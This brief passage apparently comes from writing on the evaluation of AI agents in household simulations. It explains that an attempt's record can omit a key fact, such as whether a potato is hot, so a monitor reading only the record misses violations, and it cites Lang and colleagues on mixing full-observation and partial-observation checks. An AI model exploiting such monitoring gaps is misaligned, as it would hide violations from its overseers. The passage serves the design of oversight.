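In these tests, the record of the attempt contained the violation. But the record of a household task may omit the fact that matters, such as whether the potato is hot. A monitor then can't get that fact from the record, and someone has to check the potato or the simulator's internal state. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few resource-intensive evaluations based on full observation with many less demanding ones based on partial observation.
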